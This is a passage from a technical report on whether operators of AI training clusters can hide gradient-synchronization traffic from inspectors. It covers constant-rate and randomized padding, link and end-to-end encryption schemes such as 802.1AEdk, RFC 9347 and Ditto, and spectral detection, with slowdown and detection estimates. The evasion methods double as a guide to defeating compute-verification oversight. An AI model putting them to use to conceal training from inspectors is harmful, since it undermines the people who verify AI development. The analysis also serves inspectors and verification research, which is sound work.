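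The risk is that chips now cannot start on any layer until its parameters arrive over the network. Fetching parameters ahead of time hides the delay but leaves these synchronization points in place, as *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. If the fixed rate is slightly too low, the chips stall repeatedly during the step instead of once at the end.

In *HyperParallel-FSDP*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much sharded traffic overlaps with computing when training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 16 Huawei processors. With PyTorch's standard software, 71% of the communication overlapped, and the rest took 917 milliseconds of a 3.7-second step. Their system raised the overlap to 85% and cut the non-overlapping part to 255 milliseconds of a 2.6-second step. That is still about a tenth of the step, even though the links were much faster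 than an ordinary fabric.

The system shards the model only across fast links and sends one combined gradient sum per layer across the slow ones. The chips never wait for these sums during the backward pass, so a slow sum delays training only if it is still running when the pass ends. This is nearly ideal for an operator who wants a low constant rate on the fabric.

In a larger run, Sun and colleagues trained a 505-billion-parameter model on 768 processors, and the sharding traffic took 2.9% of the step time. Their throughput implies steps of about 7.5 seconds, so the run is a fair match for the example. However, most of the model's parameters belong to experts, which had only two copies, so the gradient traffic was lighter than in the example. The team also compared only whole systems, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from overlap.

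### Tensor-parallel traffic

Communication in tensor parallelism is harder to overlap with computing because no chip in a group can continue without the others' partial results, which Karim and colleagues call a strong dependency. Li and colleagues write that the sums of these results typically cannot overlap with computing. In the example, the sums would reach the fabric only if each copy of the model spanned two racks.

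Newer methods do overlap them by cutting the work into slices, so that the chips compute one slice while the results of another are in transit. *Compass* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much still cannot overlap. With *d* slices, it is one slice's worth of computing and one slice's worth of communication. When computing and communication take equally long, four slices let three-quarters of the communication overlap with computing, if the slicing itself adds no time.

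More slices increase competition for the chip's memory and processors. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a poor choice of *d* made an operation 57% slower on average than the best choice. Their system, which picks the method for each case, ran the forward pass up to 1.42 times as fast as the widely used Megatron-LM software on GPT models and 1.17 times as fast on Llama 3 models. They used a single server with eight chips and did not test the backward pass.

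Karim and colleagues overlapped communication with computing more completely by splitting the group operation into transfers between pairs of chips and computing last the part that stays on the chip. In a forward pass through one layer split across four chips, computing took 78.5 milliseconds and communication added 43.8. Ordinary slicing removed 84% of the added time, and the new method removed 99.8%. In the attention layer, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, their best version was about 20% faster than a version without overlap at the same text length. The paper is an early preprint from Huawei engineers and has no result for a full training run.

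These results also depend on link speed, which shaping reduces. In the single-layer test, communication took 56% as long as computing. If an operator halved the rate, the transfers would take 87.6 milliseconds, and at least 9 of those could not overlap with computing under any schedule. The overlap measured at full speed is therefore an upper limit for a shaped link.

### The cost of overlap on the chip

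Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Lagom* that communication can slow the computation it overlaps with by up to 35%, because it uses some of the chip's processors and memory bandwidth. The formula for perfect overlap doesn't account for this slowdown.

On eight Nvidia A40 chips, Xu and colleagues found that computing time differed by 30% between two settings that moved a 32-megabyte all-reduce at nearly the same speed. Tuning the settings for a whole training job made it 1.07 to 1.33 times as fast as with Nvidia's standard communication library. The jobs ran on 8 or 16 chips, and the largest gains came in fully sharded training.

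The contention matters for shaping because a constant stream overlaps with all of the computing. If the dummy bytes pass through the chips' own memory, full-speed padding may slow the computing even though it delays no gradient. A low rate with little padding would probably cause less contention.

The table gives a rough calculation in which 85% of the payload overlaps, as in the better result of Sun and colleagues, and the chips wait for the rest. It leaves out contention and compares each step with the same job at full link speed and the same overlap.

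| Job and fixed rate | No overlap | 85% overlaps | Everything overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example, a tenth of full speed | 66% longer, ratio 2.3 | 11% longer, ratio 1.4 | No longer, ratio 1.3 |
| Communicates 40% of the time, two-thirds of full speed | 20% longer, ratio 2.0 | 5% longer, ratio 1.15 | No longer, ratio 1.0 |

The middle column is the most realistic for an operator with good software. The example's figure also requires the chips to process each batch in one portion, or the operator to use full sharding, because the overlapping part of the payload takes 6.2 seconds to send at that rate.

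An operator who runs several training jobs might fill the gaps with real traffic. *MLTCP* (Rajasekaran, Narang and colleagues, 2024) changes how servers share a congested link so that the bursts of different jobs take turns. On 12 servers with one chip each, the jobs settled into this pattern after about ten steps. In principle, 13 jobs like the example could take turns on one link. But the chips in a rack usually work for one job at a time, so taking turns would fill shared links higher up in the fabric and leave the gaps on each rack's uplink, where an inspector would still see one job's rhythm.

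### Rhythm and volume

All of these methods change when the bytes cross the fabric, but none reduces the payload. Padding adds bytes, delay spreads the same bytes over more time, and overlap moves them to a different part of the step.

A rack that delivers *V* bytes in every step must send at an average rate of at least *V* divided by the step time. For a ten-second step, that is 264 gigabytes a second. Making the average a hundred times lower would require steps a hundred times longer.

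Some inspectors would set a limit specifically to slow training. Scher and Thiergart discuss caps on the links between groups of chips that would leave enough bandwidth for prompts and answers but make large training runs take, say, 100 times as long. In the example, a cap of 2.7 gigabytes a second per rack, about one part in 1,350 of the rack's full speed, would slow training that much. Perfectly overlapping computing with communication would barely help, because it could save at most the 9.27 seconds of computing in a step that now lasts more than a quarter of an hour.

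Rates that might pass for serving traffic are even lower. At 125 megabytes a second per rack (one gigabit a second), sending the gradients for one step takes 5.9 hours, so the cluster completes four steps a day and its chips compute for 0.04% of the time. A run of 100,000 steps takes 67 years, compared with less than 12 days without shaping. At one megabyte a second per rack, sending the gradients for one step takes about a month.

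Sending each gradient value in fewer bits doesn't close the gap. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with 314 billion parameters, describes using an eight-bit number format for part of the communication. If the example's chips sent every gradient value in eight bits instead of sixteen, a synchronization at 125 megabytes a second would still take 2.9 hours. With one bit per value it would take 22 minutes, and the model might not be able to learn from such coarse gradients. At 125 megabytes a second, a ten-second step is long enough to synchronize the two-byte gradients of a model with about 320 million parameters, which is about 2,100 times smaller than the one in the example. Training a large model under such a limit would require the groups of chips to combine their results far less often, which is a different kind of training.

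Hiding the rhythm therefore slows training far less than hiding the volume. In the example, removing the bursts loses 7% of the training time at half speed, or little or none with good overlap. Bringing the volume down to 125 megabytes a second makes steps more than 2,000 times as long.

Traffic volume is also a more reliable measurement for an inspector than rhythm. A missing rhythm is weak evidence that a cluster isn't training, since ordinary engineering for speed already makes traffic steadier. Volume is harder to understate, and padding only increases it. If communication doesn't overlap with computation, the constant rate needed to avoid slowing training is 3.6 terabytes a second per rack, 28,800 times the one-gigabit-per-second rate.

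## Where dummy traffic is added, and how its congestion slows training

The fixed-rate calculation assumes that dummy data fills the gaps between gradient exchanges and never delays the gradients. This is easy on a single cable, because the sending port can always send real packets before dummy ones. But a fabric has thousands of senders whose packets meet inside switches, where a gradient packet from one rack can queue behind a dummy packet from another. How often this happens depends mainly on where dummy data enters and leaves the network.

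### Link padding and end-to-end padding

Link padding works on one cable at a time. The port at one end adds dummy data, and the port at the other end removes it before the switch forwards anything. End-to-end padding covers a whole path. The sending server produces dummy packets, the switches forward them like any others, and the receiving server throws them away.

In a common two-layer fabric, a packet between racks crosses four cables and three switches. Link padding fills each cable separately, so the switches forward only payload. With end-to-end padding, every dummy packet takes up capacity in all three switches. In the example cluster at full speed, each rack produces 33.4 terabytes of dummy data per step, so the switches would forward about 100 terabytes of it, compared with 7.9 terabytes of payload.

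Link padding needs more equipment than end-to-end padding. Each of the example's 4,608 chips has one fabric link, and a two-layer fabric that can carry all of them at full speed needs about the same number of links between its switches. The ports at both ends of every link, about 18,400 in total, must add and remove dummy data. Padding only the rack links would halve that number, but a tap between the switches would still record the bursts. End-to-end padding needs changes only at the 4,608 endpoints.

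The two methods also defeat different instruments:

| Instrument | With link padding | With end-to-end padding |
|---|---|---|
| Tap on a fabric cable | Constant traffic, if the operator pads that cable | Constant traffic |
| Switch counters for forwarded traffic or queues | Bursts | Constant traffic |
| Uplink device that forwards the rack's packets | Bursts | Constant traffic |
| Test packets sent through the same switches | Delays that follow the bursts | Fairly steady delays |
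| Counters in a server, upstream of the padding | Bursts | Bursts |

Link padding has to stop at an uplink device that receives and forwards packets, because that device is one end of the cable. Link padding can still hide traffic patterns from a tap, which only copies the light in the fibre.

The test-packet method comes from research on cloud security. *Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat et al., 2019) describes how an attacker who rents a machine near the victim's can send packets through the same switch, time their delay and infer the shape of the victim's encrypted traffic. An inspector with one server on the fabric could in principle do the same. Link padding would not prevent this, because the payload still queues inside the switches with its original timing.

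Link padding protects against cable taps and little else. End-to-end padding defeats most monitoring instruments outside the servers, but it puts dummy packets in the same queues as the gradients.

### What a tap sees on an idle link

Operators need link padding to hide gradient bursts because a normal tap feeds a receiver that can tell packets from the idle symbols that high-speed Ethernet ports send between them. The receiver can do this because idle symbols follow a fixed, public code, which keeps both ends of the link synchronised. Since the ports transmit continuously, the fibre is about as bright while the chips compute as it is during a gradient burst, and a detector that measured only brightness would miss the rhythm.

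Ordinary link encryption doesn't hide gradient synchronization. MACsec, the usual standard for encrypting Ethernet links, encrypts each packet but doesn't change the gaps between packets. *MAC Privacy Protection Overview* (Fedyk and Seaman, 2022), a briefing on a then-draft privacy addition to MACsec, lists packet sizes, frequency and addresses as information an observer can still use. A tap on an encrypted link in the example would record 0.73 seconds of packets and then 9.27 seconds of idle symbols.

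Some optical equipment encrypts the whole bit stream, including the idle symbols. A tap on such a line picks up constant, random-looking data, and the operator loses no bandwidth because the port was sending idle symbols anyway. Manufacturers sell this equipment mainly for long lines between sites, so fitting it to thousands of short cables inside a building would be unusual and probably expensive.

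In all these cases, switch counters still show the bursts, even where a tap on the cable would record a constant signal, because they count packets and their bytes but not idle symbols. If the dummy data consists of proper packets, what a counter records depends on its position. A counter between the padding layer and the cable records the constant stream, while one on the other side of the padding layer records the payload.

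### Systems that already pad traffic

IEEE 802.1's *802.1AEdk*, which became an official standard in August 2023, defines link padding for MACsec. Before encryption, the port wraps packets in new frames that carry only the addresses of the two ends of the cable. In the simpler mode, the port hides the original header and can round up the packet's size. In the stronger mode, which Fedyk and Seaman call a privacy channel, the port sends frames of one fixed size at regular intervals and packs, splits or pads the real packets to fit.

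The port chooses a mode based on each packet's priority, and the channel makes room for more urgent packets sent outside it. Gradients sent outside the channel would interrupt its regular frames, and each interruption would reveal a burst, so an operator would have to send them inside the channel at its fixed rate. The standard lets the transmitter choose how much padding to add, which trades privacy against efficiency and delay.

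IPsec, which encrypts traffic between two points on an IP network, has a similar option. *RFC 9347* (Hopps) specifies a tunnel that sends packets of one size at a constant rate. The operator chooses a bandwidth and a packet size, and the number of packets per second is the bandwidth divided by the packet size. The sender fits real packets into these fixed-size ones, splitting the real packets where necessary, and adds padding only when it has no real data left to send.

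This is far more efficient than the older IPsec method, which put at most one real packet in each padded packet, so a 1,500-byte packet inside a 9,000-byte one needed almost five times its own size in overhead. With the newer method, headers add 0.65% for 9,000-byte packets and 4.02% for 1,500-byte packets, which would lengthen the gradient burst in the example by 5 to 29 milliseconds. The newer method also adds little delay per packet. Hopps calculates about 7 microseconds for a small packet in a 9,000-byte tunnel at 10 gigabits a second, which would shrink to under 0.2 microseconds at 400 gigabits a second.

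strongSwan's *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, a manual page for an open-source IPsec program, documents the method, so it exists in software as well as on paper. But a 400-gigabit port that sends 9,000-byte packets without a break sends about 5.5 million a second, and the padding equipment would have to assemble and encrypt every one of them. In a training cluster this is work for the network card, not for ordinary software on a processor.

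Ditto has the highest measured speed of these systems. Meier, Lenders and Vanbever (2022) built it for programmable switches that connect an organisation's sites over long-distance lines. The switch at one site adds the padding and the switch at the other removes it. Ditto sends packets in a repeating pattern of sizes, such as 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. An 800-byte packet goes out in the next 1,000-byte place with 200 bytes of padding. Each place in the pattern has two queues, one for real packets and one for dummies, and the switch sends a dummy only if the real queue is empty.

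The pattern of packet sizes determines how many bytes are wasted. In Meier and colleagues' example, a quarter of the packets have 500 bytes, a quarter have 1,000 and half have 1,500. Padding them all to 1,500 adds a third to the traffic. The four-place pattern needs no padding, but the switch may have to send more dummy packets when the sizes arrive in an unsuitable order. Gradient transfers probably consist mostly of full-size packets, so in a training cluster padding would waste little, and nearly all the waste would come from filling idle time.

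Ditto ran at 100 gigabits a second with almost no effect on performance as long as the payload stayed below 70 gigabits a second. Above that load, it starts to affect performance but still hides the traffic, according to APNIC's article *ditto prevents traffic-analysis attacks in WANs* (2022). Meier and colleagues consider this enough because most long-distance networks run at well under 60% of capacity, but gradient bursts can fill the link completely.

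*Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable estimate of Ditto's bandwidth overhead. For recorded visits to Facebook, GitHub and Google over a 100-megabit home connection, the researchers calculated that Ditto would add dummy data equal to between 149% and 346% of the original traffic. They also found that Ditto needs six of the switch's ports and nine priority queues for just three patterns. The paper promotes a rival system, and web browsing is nothing like gradient traffic, but the use of switch ports would matter in a fabric where every port is already cabled.

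In Pacer, which takes the end-to-end approach, software beneath a cloud customer's virtual machine sends packets on a schedule, using a dummy whenever the customer has no real packet ready. With documents divided into two groups by size, hiding which document in a group a client had requested lowered throughput by an average of 6.8% and used 150% more bandwidth, a padding ratio of 2.5.

Mehta and colleagues keep the overhead this low by letting the schedule depend on anything that isn't secret. A schedule can start when a request arrives, and it can differ between a document and a video if the file type may be known. An operator who wants to hide training can't do the same, because the start of each gradient exchange is the secret, and a schedule that began with it would reproduce the rhythm. According to Mehta and colleagues, a sender whose schedule can't adapt in this way has to transmit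 at its peak rate all the time. Their design also assumes that the protected machine doesn't call on others in the cloud, but servers in a training cluster do little on their own.

| System | Where the dummy data travels | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 802.1AEdk | One cable | Set by the hardware | Set by the transmitter |
| RFC 9347 | A tunnel between two points | Set by the hardware | Headers of 0.65% to 4%, plus padding in idle time |
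| Ditto | The line between two switches | 100 Gb/s, of which 70 payload without loss | Ratio of 2.5 to 4.5 on web traffic |
| Pacer | From server to client | 6.8% less throughput | Ratio of 2.5 on documents |

The example's ports run at four times the speed of Ditto's, so one rack's 72 links carry as much as 288 of Ditto's. The newest network cards run at eight times Ditto's speed. Switch chips as a whole are fast enough that a faster version of Ditto seems possible, though 802.1AEdk hardware would be a more natural way to build it. None of the tests behind these figures involved a training job.

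### When dummy packets meet gradients

Constant-rate shaping should cause less congestion than its traffic volume suggests. When shaping runs at full speed, a rack sends dummy packets only when it has no gradients to send. If all 64 racks begin their exchange at the same moment, the fabric carries no dummy traffic for 0.73 seconds, and congestion is the same as in a cluster without padding.

Racks don't all start at the same moment, however. If one rack finishes computing 0.3 seconds late, the racks that need its data wait, and dummy packets fill their links. Dummy packets also fill the short gaps in some exchanges while a chip waits for its neighbour's partial sum. If several jobs share the fabric, one job sends dummy packets while another sends gradients. In all these cases, real and dummy packets can meet at a switch.

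A switch holds packets in a queue when several inputs send to the same output at once. If 10 megabytes are queued for a 400-gigabit output and new packets arrive at half the output's speed, the queue clears in 0.4 milliseconds. If they arrive at full speed, the queue never clears, and every later packet waits 0.2 milliseconds behind it. Queues in an ordinary training fabric empty during long idle periods, which full-speed end-to-end padding removes. If the links between switches have less total capacity than the server ports, the fabric cannot carry full-speed padding.

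When queues grow, the network usually responds in one of two ways. A switch can mark passing packets, and the receiver reports the marks to the sender, which slows down. Or the switch can send a pause signal to the port before it, which stops sending until the queue has shrunk. Pausing helps prevent packet loss, which the fast transfer methods used in training handle badly, but it also delays gradients headed for uncongested destinations. If the paused port's queue fills up, it pauses the ports behind it.

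A sender can't slow down in response to these signals and also keep a constant rate. Hopps therefore defines two modes. In the first, the sender ignores congestion, which the standard permits only where the user controls the whole path and can guarantee the bandwidth. In the second, the sender slows down when the network is congested. Observers can see the rate change, but it reveals nothing about the hidden traffic as long as that traffic didn't cause the congestion. Pacer makes the same argument for suspending its schedule. The argument holds for a small customer of a large cloud, but in a cluster where one training job produces most of the traffic, the congestion could easily follow the training steps.

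Congestion on one link can delay every worker, because an all-reduce is complete only when every part of the sum has arrived. The risk grows with the number of links. Suppose each link has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being congested in any step, independently of the others. Congestion then occurs in 0.4% of steps for a job with four links, and in 99% of steps for a job with the example's 4,608 links.

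### An experiment with competing traffic

The most detailed measurements of how other traffic slows an all-reduce come from Salamy's 2022 MIT master's thesis, *Network Requirements for Distributed Machine Learning Training in the Cloud*. Salamy connected four servers, each with one Nvidia A100 chip, to a single switch and limited every link to 25 gigabits a second. The servers trained three image classifiers and BERT-large, an early language model with 366 million parameters, and summed their gradients with a ring all-reduce.

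Salamy then put competing traffic on one link of the ring. Some runs used a few long, steady streams. Others used many short transfers modelled on web search, sent either at an even rate or with a one-millisecond peak every ten milliseconds at three times the average rate. For the web-search runs, three servers trained while the fourth sent the competing traffic to one of them.

Small amounts of competing traffic did not slow the jobs that needed little bandwidth. The classifier ResNet-50 needs 7.7 gigabits a second to train at full speed, and its steps did not lengthen until steady streams took up 18.1 of the link's 25 gigabits a second. With evenly paced web-search traffic, the slowdown began at 15.8 gigabits a second. BERT-large needs 19 gigabits a second, and when it used the same direct-memory transfers as large training clusters, any competing traffic slowed it down. ResNet-50 roughly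 fits the fixed-rate arithmetic for perfect overlap, which predicts no delay while the remaining bandwidth covers the payload. BERT-large does not, because it slowed while about 6 gigabits a second were still free. Its chips were probably idle during part of each exchange, so any loss of link speed lengthened the step.

At high loads, steps grew by more than the lost bandwidth would explain, even assuming that communication does not overlap with computation. When web-search traffic took up 80% of the link, steps became up to 4 times as long for ResNet-50 and 8 times as long for BERT-large. BERT-large sends about 1.8 gigabytes per step in this set-up, which takes 0.57 seconds at full speed and 2.9 seconds on a fifth of the link. Its 0.84-second step should therefore have grown to about 3.1 seconds, less than 4 times as long. The same calculation for ResNet-50 gives a step about twice as long.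 For both models, the measured slowdown was about double the calculated one.

Salamy reached a similar figure in another way. A BERT-large step took 5.2 seconds alongside 19.8 gigabits a second of bursty web-search traffic, although the leftover bandwidth would have allowed 2.6 seconds. The training job could not use all of the remaining capacity because the competing transfers started and stopped faster than the senders could adjust. On a saturated link, the job left 1.1 to 1.6 gigabits a second unused (about 5% of the link) when the competing traffic was steady, and 2.3 to 2.8 (about 10%) when it came in short transfers.

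A constant stream of dummy packets resembles steady traffic, and irregular padding would probably slow training more at the same average volume. Traffic peaks mattered little at 30% load, but at 80% they made steps longer and less predictable. Across all models at high load, the slowest 1% of steps took on average at least 60% longer than the mean, and such delays would be far more frequent in a job with thousands of links than in one with four.

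The ring also ran only as fast as its slowest link, which Salamy confirmed by recording the traffic of individual servers. Servers with uncongested links did not slow their sending to match. In the ResNet-50 run at 80% load, one of them averaged 7.2 gigabits a second, while the server behind the congested link averaged 4.1.

These experiments are old. Their largest model had about 1,800 times fewer parameters than the model in the example, and their links were 16 times slower. The competing traffic also never gave way to the gradients, so it is a better model for dummy packets from a separate program, or from other jobs on the same fabric, than for a sender that replaces dummies with gradients as soon as it has any.

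### Newer and larger clusters

Training jobs that share a link can run much faster when their bursts of traffic don't overlap. Rajasekaran and colleagues made the bursts of different jobs take turns on links running at 50 gigabits a second. This shortened the average step by up to half and the slowest 1% of steps by up to three-quarters, and switches dropped or marked up to 14.6 times fewer packets. In earlier work, members of the team gave one of two image-model jobs 60% of a shared link and the other 40%. Both jobs ran 1.23 times as fast as with an equal split, because the uneven shares pushed their bursts apart.

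Two training jobs can take turns using the network because each has quiet periods. Constant dummy traffic has none, so this kind of improvement is impossible unless the dummy traffic yields to payload.

The best figures for the links used in current language-model training are still the speeds that Khashab and colleagues measured on conventional Ethernet, 300 gigabits a second for the median pair of chips and 25 for the worst. Nvidia sells a faster alternative, so its engineers may not have tuned this network as carefully as a determined operator would. Still, these low speeds occurred without any dummy traffic, so network quality could matter more than the padding.

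Neither team trained a model while sending dummy packets, so any figure for a padded language-model run at 400 gigabits a second is an extrapolation.

### Giving gradients priority

Switches can sort packets into queues of different priority, so giving dummy packets the lowest priority seems an obvious remedy, and it would greatly reduce the delay they cause. With strict priority, a gradient packet waits for at most one dummy packet, the one the port has already started to send. For a 9,000-byte packet at 400 gigabits a second, this wait is 0.18 microseconds per switch, too short to matter even for tensor-parallel traffic, which tolerates delays of tens of microseconds. Dummy packets would still take up buffer memory, so the operator would also have to limit how much they can fill.

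On a padded link, sending real packets ahead of dummy ones reveals nothing to an observer on the cable, because the port chooses what to send before it encrypts, and the encrypted stream looks the same either way. Ditto works like this, and so can any sender that chooses between its own real and dummy packets.

Prioritizing gradients over dummies inside the fabric conflicts with the purpose of end-to-end padding, because packets must carry a mark that distinguishes the two, and the inspector can read that mark too. A tap that counted only high-priority packets would reveal the bursts again, as would per-queue switch counters. Hopps's standard avoids this leak by advising senders not to copy a real packet's priority field to the outside of the tunnel by default. The switches then cannot distinguish gradients from dummies, so gradients queue with everything else.

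An operator can also encrypt the links, which hides the priority marks from taps but not from switch counters or a metering device that forwards packets. Giving dummy packets low priority would remove most of the congestion, but it suits only an operator who doesn't mind what the switches record. If the inspector trusts only taps, this could hide synchronization with little slowdown, though link padding would do the same without sending dummy packets through the switches.

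### A range for the example

The table applies these measurements to the example cluster and compares each case with the ten-second step, in which the exchange takes 0.73 seconds. It assumes that the chips can't compute during the exchange, as in the simplest version of the fixed-rate arithmetic.

| Case | Exchange | Step | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link padding at full speed, headers only | 0.74 to 0.76 s | Up to 0.3% longer | RFC 9347's overheads, applied to a link |
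| Link padding, payload limited to 70% of the link | 1.05 s | 3% longer | Ditto at 100 Gb/s, extrapolated to 400 |
| End-to-end padding, links reach 300 Gb/s | 0.98 s | 2% longer | Measured without padding on 64 servers, extrapolated |
| End-to-end padding, exchange takes twice as long | 1.47 s | 7% longer | Salamy's factor of two at 25 Gb/s, extrapolated |
| Dummy traffic takes 80% of every link and never yields | 7.3 s | 66% longer | Same factor, on a fifth of the link, extrapolated |
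| One link in the ring falls to 25 Gb/s | 11.7 s | 110% longer | Worst pair without padding, extrapolated |

A competent operator would probably end up in one of the first four rows, where padding lengthens steps by between almost nothing and 7%. The fifth row describes a poor design, since there is no reason for a shaped sender to keep sending dummies while gradients wait. The last row describes a fault the operator would want to repair with or without padding, but constant padding might hide it from ordinary monitoring, because a healthy port waiting for a slow one would send dummies instead of going idle.

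Salamy's factors of 4 and 8 do not apply to the example's whole step. Salamy's jobs needed between a third and three-quarters of the link without competition, whereas the example uses its links 7% of the time. The slowdown is larger for jobs that communicate more. If a job spends 40% of its step exchanging data, a 70% limit on payload makes its steps 17% longer, and doubling the exchange time makes them 40% longer. Overlap between computing and communication would reduce these figures, as it does for the fixed rate.

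A low fixed rate lengthens each training step but also reduces these delays. At half speed, each chip in the example sends 200 gigabits a second, which even a link limited to 300 can carry. The step takes 7% longer, but the queues have spare capacity in which to empty. Full speed adds no delay in theory, but it leaves no spare capacity to absorb an uneven load. For end-to-end padding, half speed is therefore likely to be the safer choice, and it halves the dummy data that the switches have to carry.

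## Randomized shaping and what repeated observation recovers

Randomized shaping hides the timing of gradient traffic only if the sender draws its schedule of rates independently of the payload. If the sender instead forwards payload as soon as it arrives and adds a random amount of padding, the traffic can look just as irregular over a short period, but a long recording reveals the training cadence.

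### Schedules drawn without regard to the payload

A schedule that doesn't depend on the payload hides timing as well as a fixed rate does. The cable would carry the same traffic if the chips were idle, so even a year of recordings contains no trace of the training steps.

A random schedule makes the chips wait a little longer than a fixed rate does. If each rack in the example cluster changes its rate every tenth of a second, with every rate from zero to full speed equally likely, the average is half speed. A fixed rate of half speed delivers the gradients in 1.47 seconds. With random rates, the delivery time varies by about 0.22 seconds (one standard deviation). If every rack draws its own schedule, the all-reduce waits for the slowest of 64 racks, which adds at least half a second on average. Steps then take about 11.3 seconds, compared with 10.7 at the fixed rate.

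A random schedule can also, by chance, keep rates low for a long time while gradients sit in a queue. If the operator lets the chips wait, the traffic reveals nothing. If the sender exceeds the schedule to clear the queue, it does so only when payload is waiting. In synchronous training, that happens at about the same point in every step, so the excess traffic exposes the cadence again.

### Fixed and variable intervals

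Random schedules do have one advantage over fixed rates, because payload can disturb the timing of real equipment. Fu, Graham and colleagues (2003), in *Analytical and Empirical Analysis of Countermeasures to Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured this with two gateways joined by a router. The sending gateway transmitted one fixed-size packet every 10 milliseconds, using a dummy if it had no payload. The payload arrived at either 10 or 40 packets a second, and an eavesdropper on the cable had to work out which.

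The average interval was the same at both payload rates, so it didn't help the eavesdropper tell them apart. But each arriving payload packet could briefly delay the gateway's timer, so the intervals varied slightly more at the higher rate. The eavesdropper identified the payload rate almost every time from the spread of 1,000 intervals, about ten seconds of traffic.

Other traffic on the network weakened the signal but did not remove it. With a shared link 40% full, the eavesdropper was still right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the Texas A&M campus, accuracy stayed high for most of a day. Between Ohio and Texas, on a path through more than a dozen routers, it still exceeded 65% in quiet hours.

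Fu and colleagues then drew the intervals at random around the same 10-millisecond average. As the intervals became more variable, accuracy with 2,000 samples fell quickly towards 50%. Under their theory, with a standard deviation of one millisecond, 99% accuracy would require more than 100 billion intervals. Collecting that many would take more than 30 years at 100 packets a second.

Their formula also shows how the protection scales. If the higher payload rate increases the variance of the intervals by a small fraction *e*, the eavesdropper's error rate after *n* intervals is roughly

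4/(*n* × *e*²)

If an operator makes the leak ten times smaller, the inspector needs a hundred times as many packets. Fast links make these easier to collect, since a 400-gigabit port that continuously sends 9,000-byte packets sends 100 billion of them in about five hours.

This comparison covers only the number of packets. The gateways in the experiment were ordinary computers that timed packets in software, while a network card would time them in hardware. The experiment does not show how much a gradient burst would disturb hardware timing. The inspector would also need a tap that can time packets less than 200 nanoseconds apart. The result is a reason to test padding hardware under load before assuming that its rate is constant.

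### Random padding on top of the payload

If the sender never delays payload, every gradient burst crosses the cable at its usual time, and the random padding only partly obscures it. Because the padding varies from step to step while the bursts keep the same rhythm, an inspector can remove most of the padding's effect by averaging over many steps.

A spectrum does this averaging. To test one frequency, the inspector multiplies the traffic readings by a wave of that frequency and adds up the products. Suppose the traffic contains a periodic component of amplitude *A* in random noise of standard deviation *s*, and the inspector has *n* readings. At the right frequency the periodic contributions all add up, to *nA*/2. The noise contributions partly cancel, so their sum grows only as *s*√*n*. The spectrum shows the squares of these sums, so the periodic component exceeds the average noise by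 a factor of about

*nA*²/(4*s*²)

The factor grows in proportion to the length of the recording. If the operator doubles the noise, the inspector has to record for four times as long, but this is a much smaller burden than the extra padding is for the operator.

The inspector also has to set a threshold that noise alone will rarely exceed. With only noise, the chance that the power at any one frequency exceeds *x* times the average noise power is e^−*x*. Ten readings a second for a day give 864,000 readings and 432,000 separate frequencies to test. To keep the chance of a false alarm across all of them at 0.1%, the threshold has to be about 20 times the average noise power, since ln(432,000/0.001) ≈ 20.

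If the periodic component is 1% as large as the noise, the factor after a day is 864,000 × 0.01² / 4, or about 22. That is just above the threshold, and because noise also affects the measured value, the inspector would detect the component about 63% of the time. After two days the factor is 43 and the threshold is still below 21, so detection is almost certain.

### What the spectral calculation assumes

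The calculation depends above all on a steady cadence. In a one-day recording, neighbouring frequencies differ by one cycle per day. The example cluster completes 8,640 steps a day, so a change of just over a millisecond in the average step length moves the cadence to the next frequency. Kimpson and colleagues report that temperature alone shifts training throughput by 1% to 2% over a day. A 1% drift would spread the signal over about 86 frequencies and reduce the factor at each from 22 to about 0.25, far too little to notice.

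An inspector can recover much of this loss by cutting the recording into pieces in which the cadence hardly changes and adding up their spectra. With pieces of 1,000 seconds, the smallest component detectable in a day's recording rises from about 1% of the noise to about 1.6%, provided the inspector knows how the cadence drifted. If the inspector has to search for the drift, the signal must be stronger, because testing many possible drifts makes it more likely that noise alone will match one of them.

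The formula also assumes that the noise is independent from one reading to the next and equally strong at all frequencies. If the padding varies more strongly near the cadence, the inspector needs a longer recording. Finally, the formula assumes that the declared work has no periodic pattern of its own and that the readings are genuine.

### Random padding in the example cluster

Padding alone cannot add enough noise to hide the example's bursts to the 1% level. Each rack sends at 3.6 terabytes a second for 0.73 seconds of every ten, so its traffic has a component of about 0.52 terabytes a second at the frequency of the bursts. For that component to be 1% of the noise, the noise would need a standard deviation of 52 terabytes a second, more than 14 times what the rack's links can carry.

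Bursts fill the links, leaving no room for padding. Suppose the sender adds random padding only between bursts, at a rate anywhere from zero to full speed. This removes about half of the component and creates noise with a standard deviation of about 1 terabyte a second. At 10 readings a second, the cadence crosses the 0.1% false-alarm threshold after about 75 seconds, or eight steps. An inspector could spot the bursts even sooner by looking for seven full-speed readings in a row.

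Random padding has a padding ratio of 7.3 in this case, the same as a constant half-speed rate. It doesn't lengthen the steps, while the constant rate makes them 7% longer, but it hides the cadence for little more than a minute.

The 1% figure is more relevant to an operator who follows a random schedule and sometimes breaks it. If the schedule varies between zero and full speed, its standard deviation is also about 1 terabyte a second. Sending an extra 50 gigabytes, about 2% of the gradients, at the same point in every step would produce a component 1% as large as that. If the steps keep a steady cadence, a day or two of recording would reveal it.

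### Shaping with a privacy budget

Some systems let the traffic loosely follow the payload and calculate a limit on how much this can reveal. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) uses differential privacy, which was developed for publishing statistics from a database without exposing individual records. At regular intervals the sender measures how much payload is waiting, adds a random number to the measurement and sends the resulting number of bytes. It adds dummy bytes if the random number is positive and leaves some payload in the queue if it is negative.

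The privacy budget, written ε, limits how much an observer can learn. It applies to two payload streams that differ by no more than a chosen amount of data, Δ, within a chosen time window. Apart from a small failure probability δ, any traffic pattern is at most e^ε times as likely under one stream as under the other. A smaller ε therefore gives better protection, but needs more noise. The standard deviation of the noise is

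(Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For the example cluster, one stream would include a gradient exchange and the other would not, so Δ is 2.64 terabytes. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise is 12.8 terabytes in every interval. A rack's links would need about three and a half seconds at full speed to send that much.

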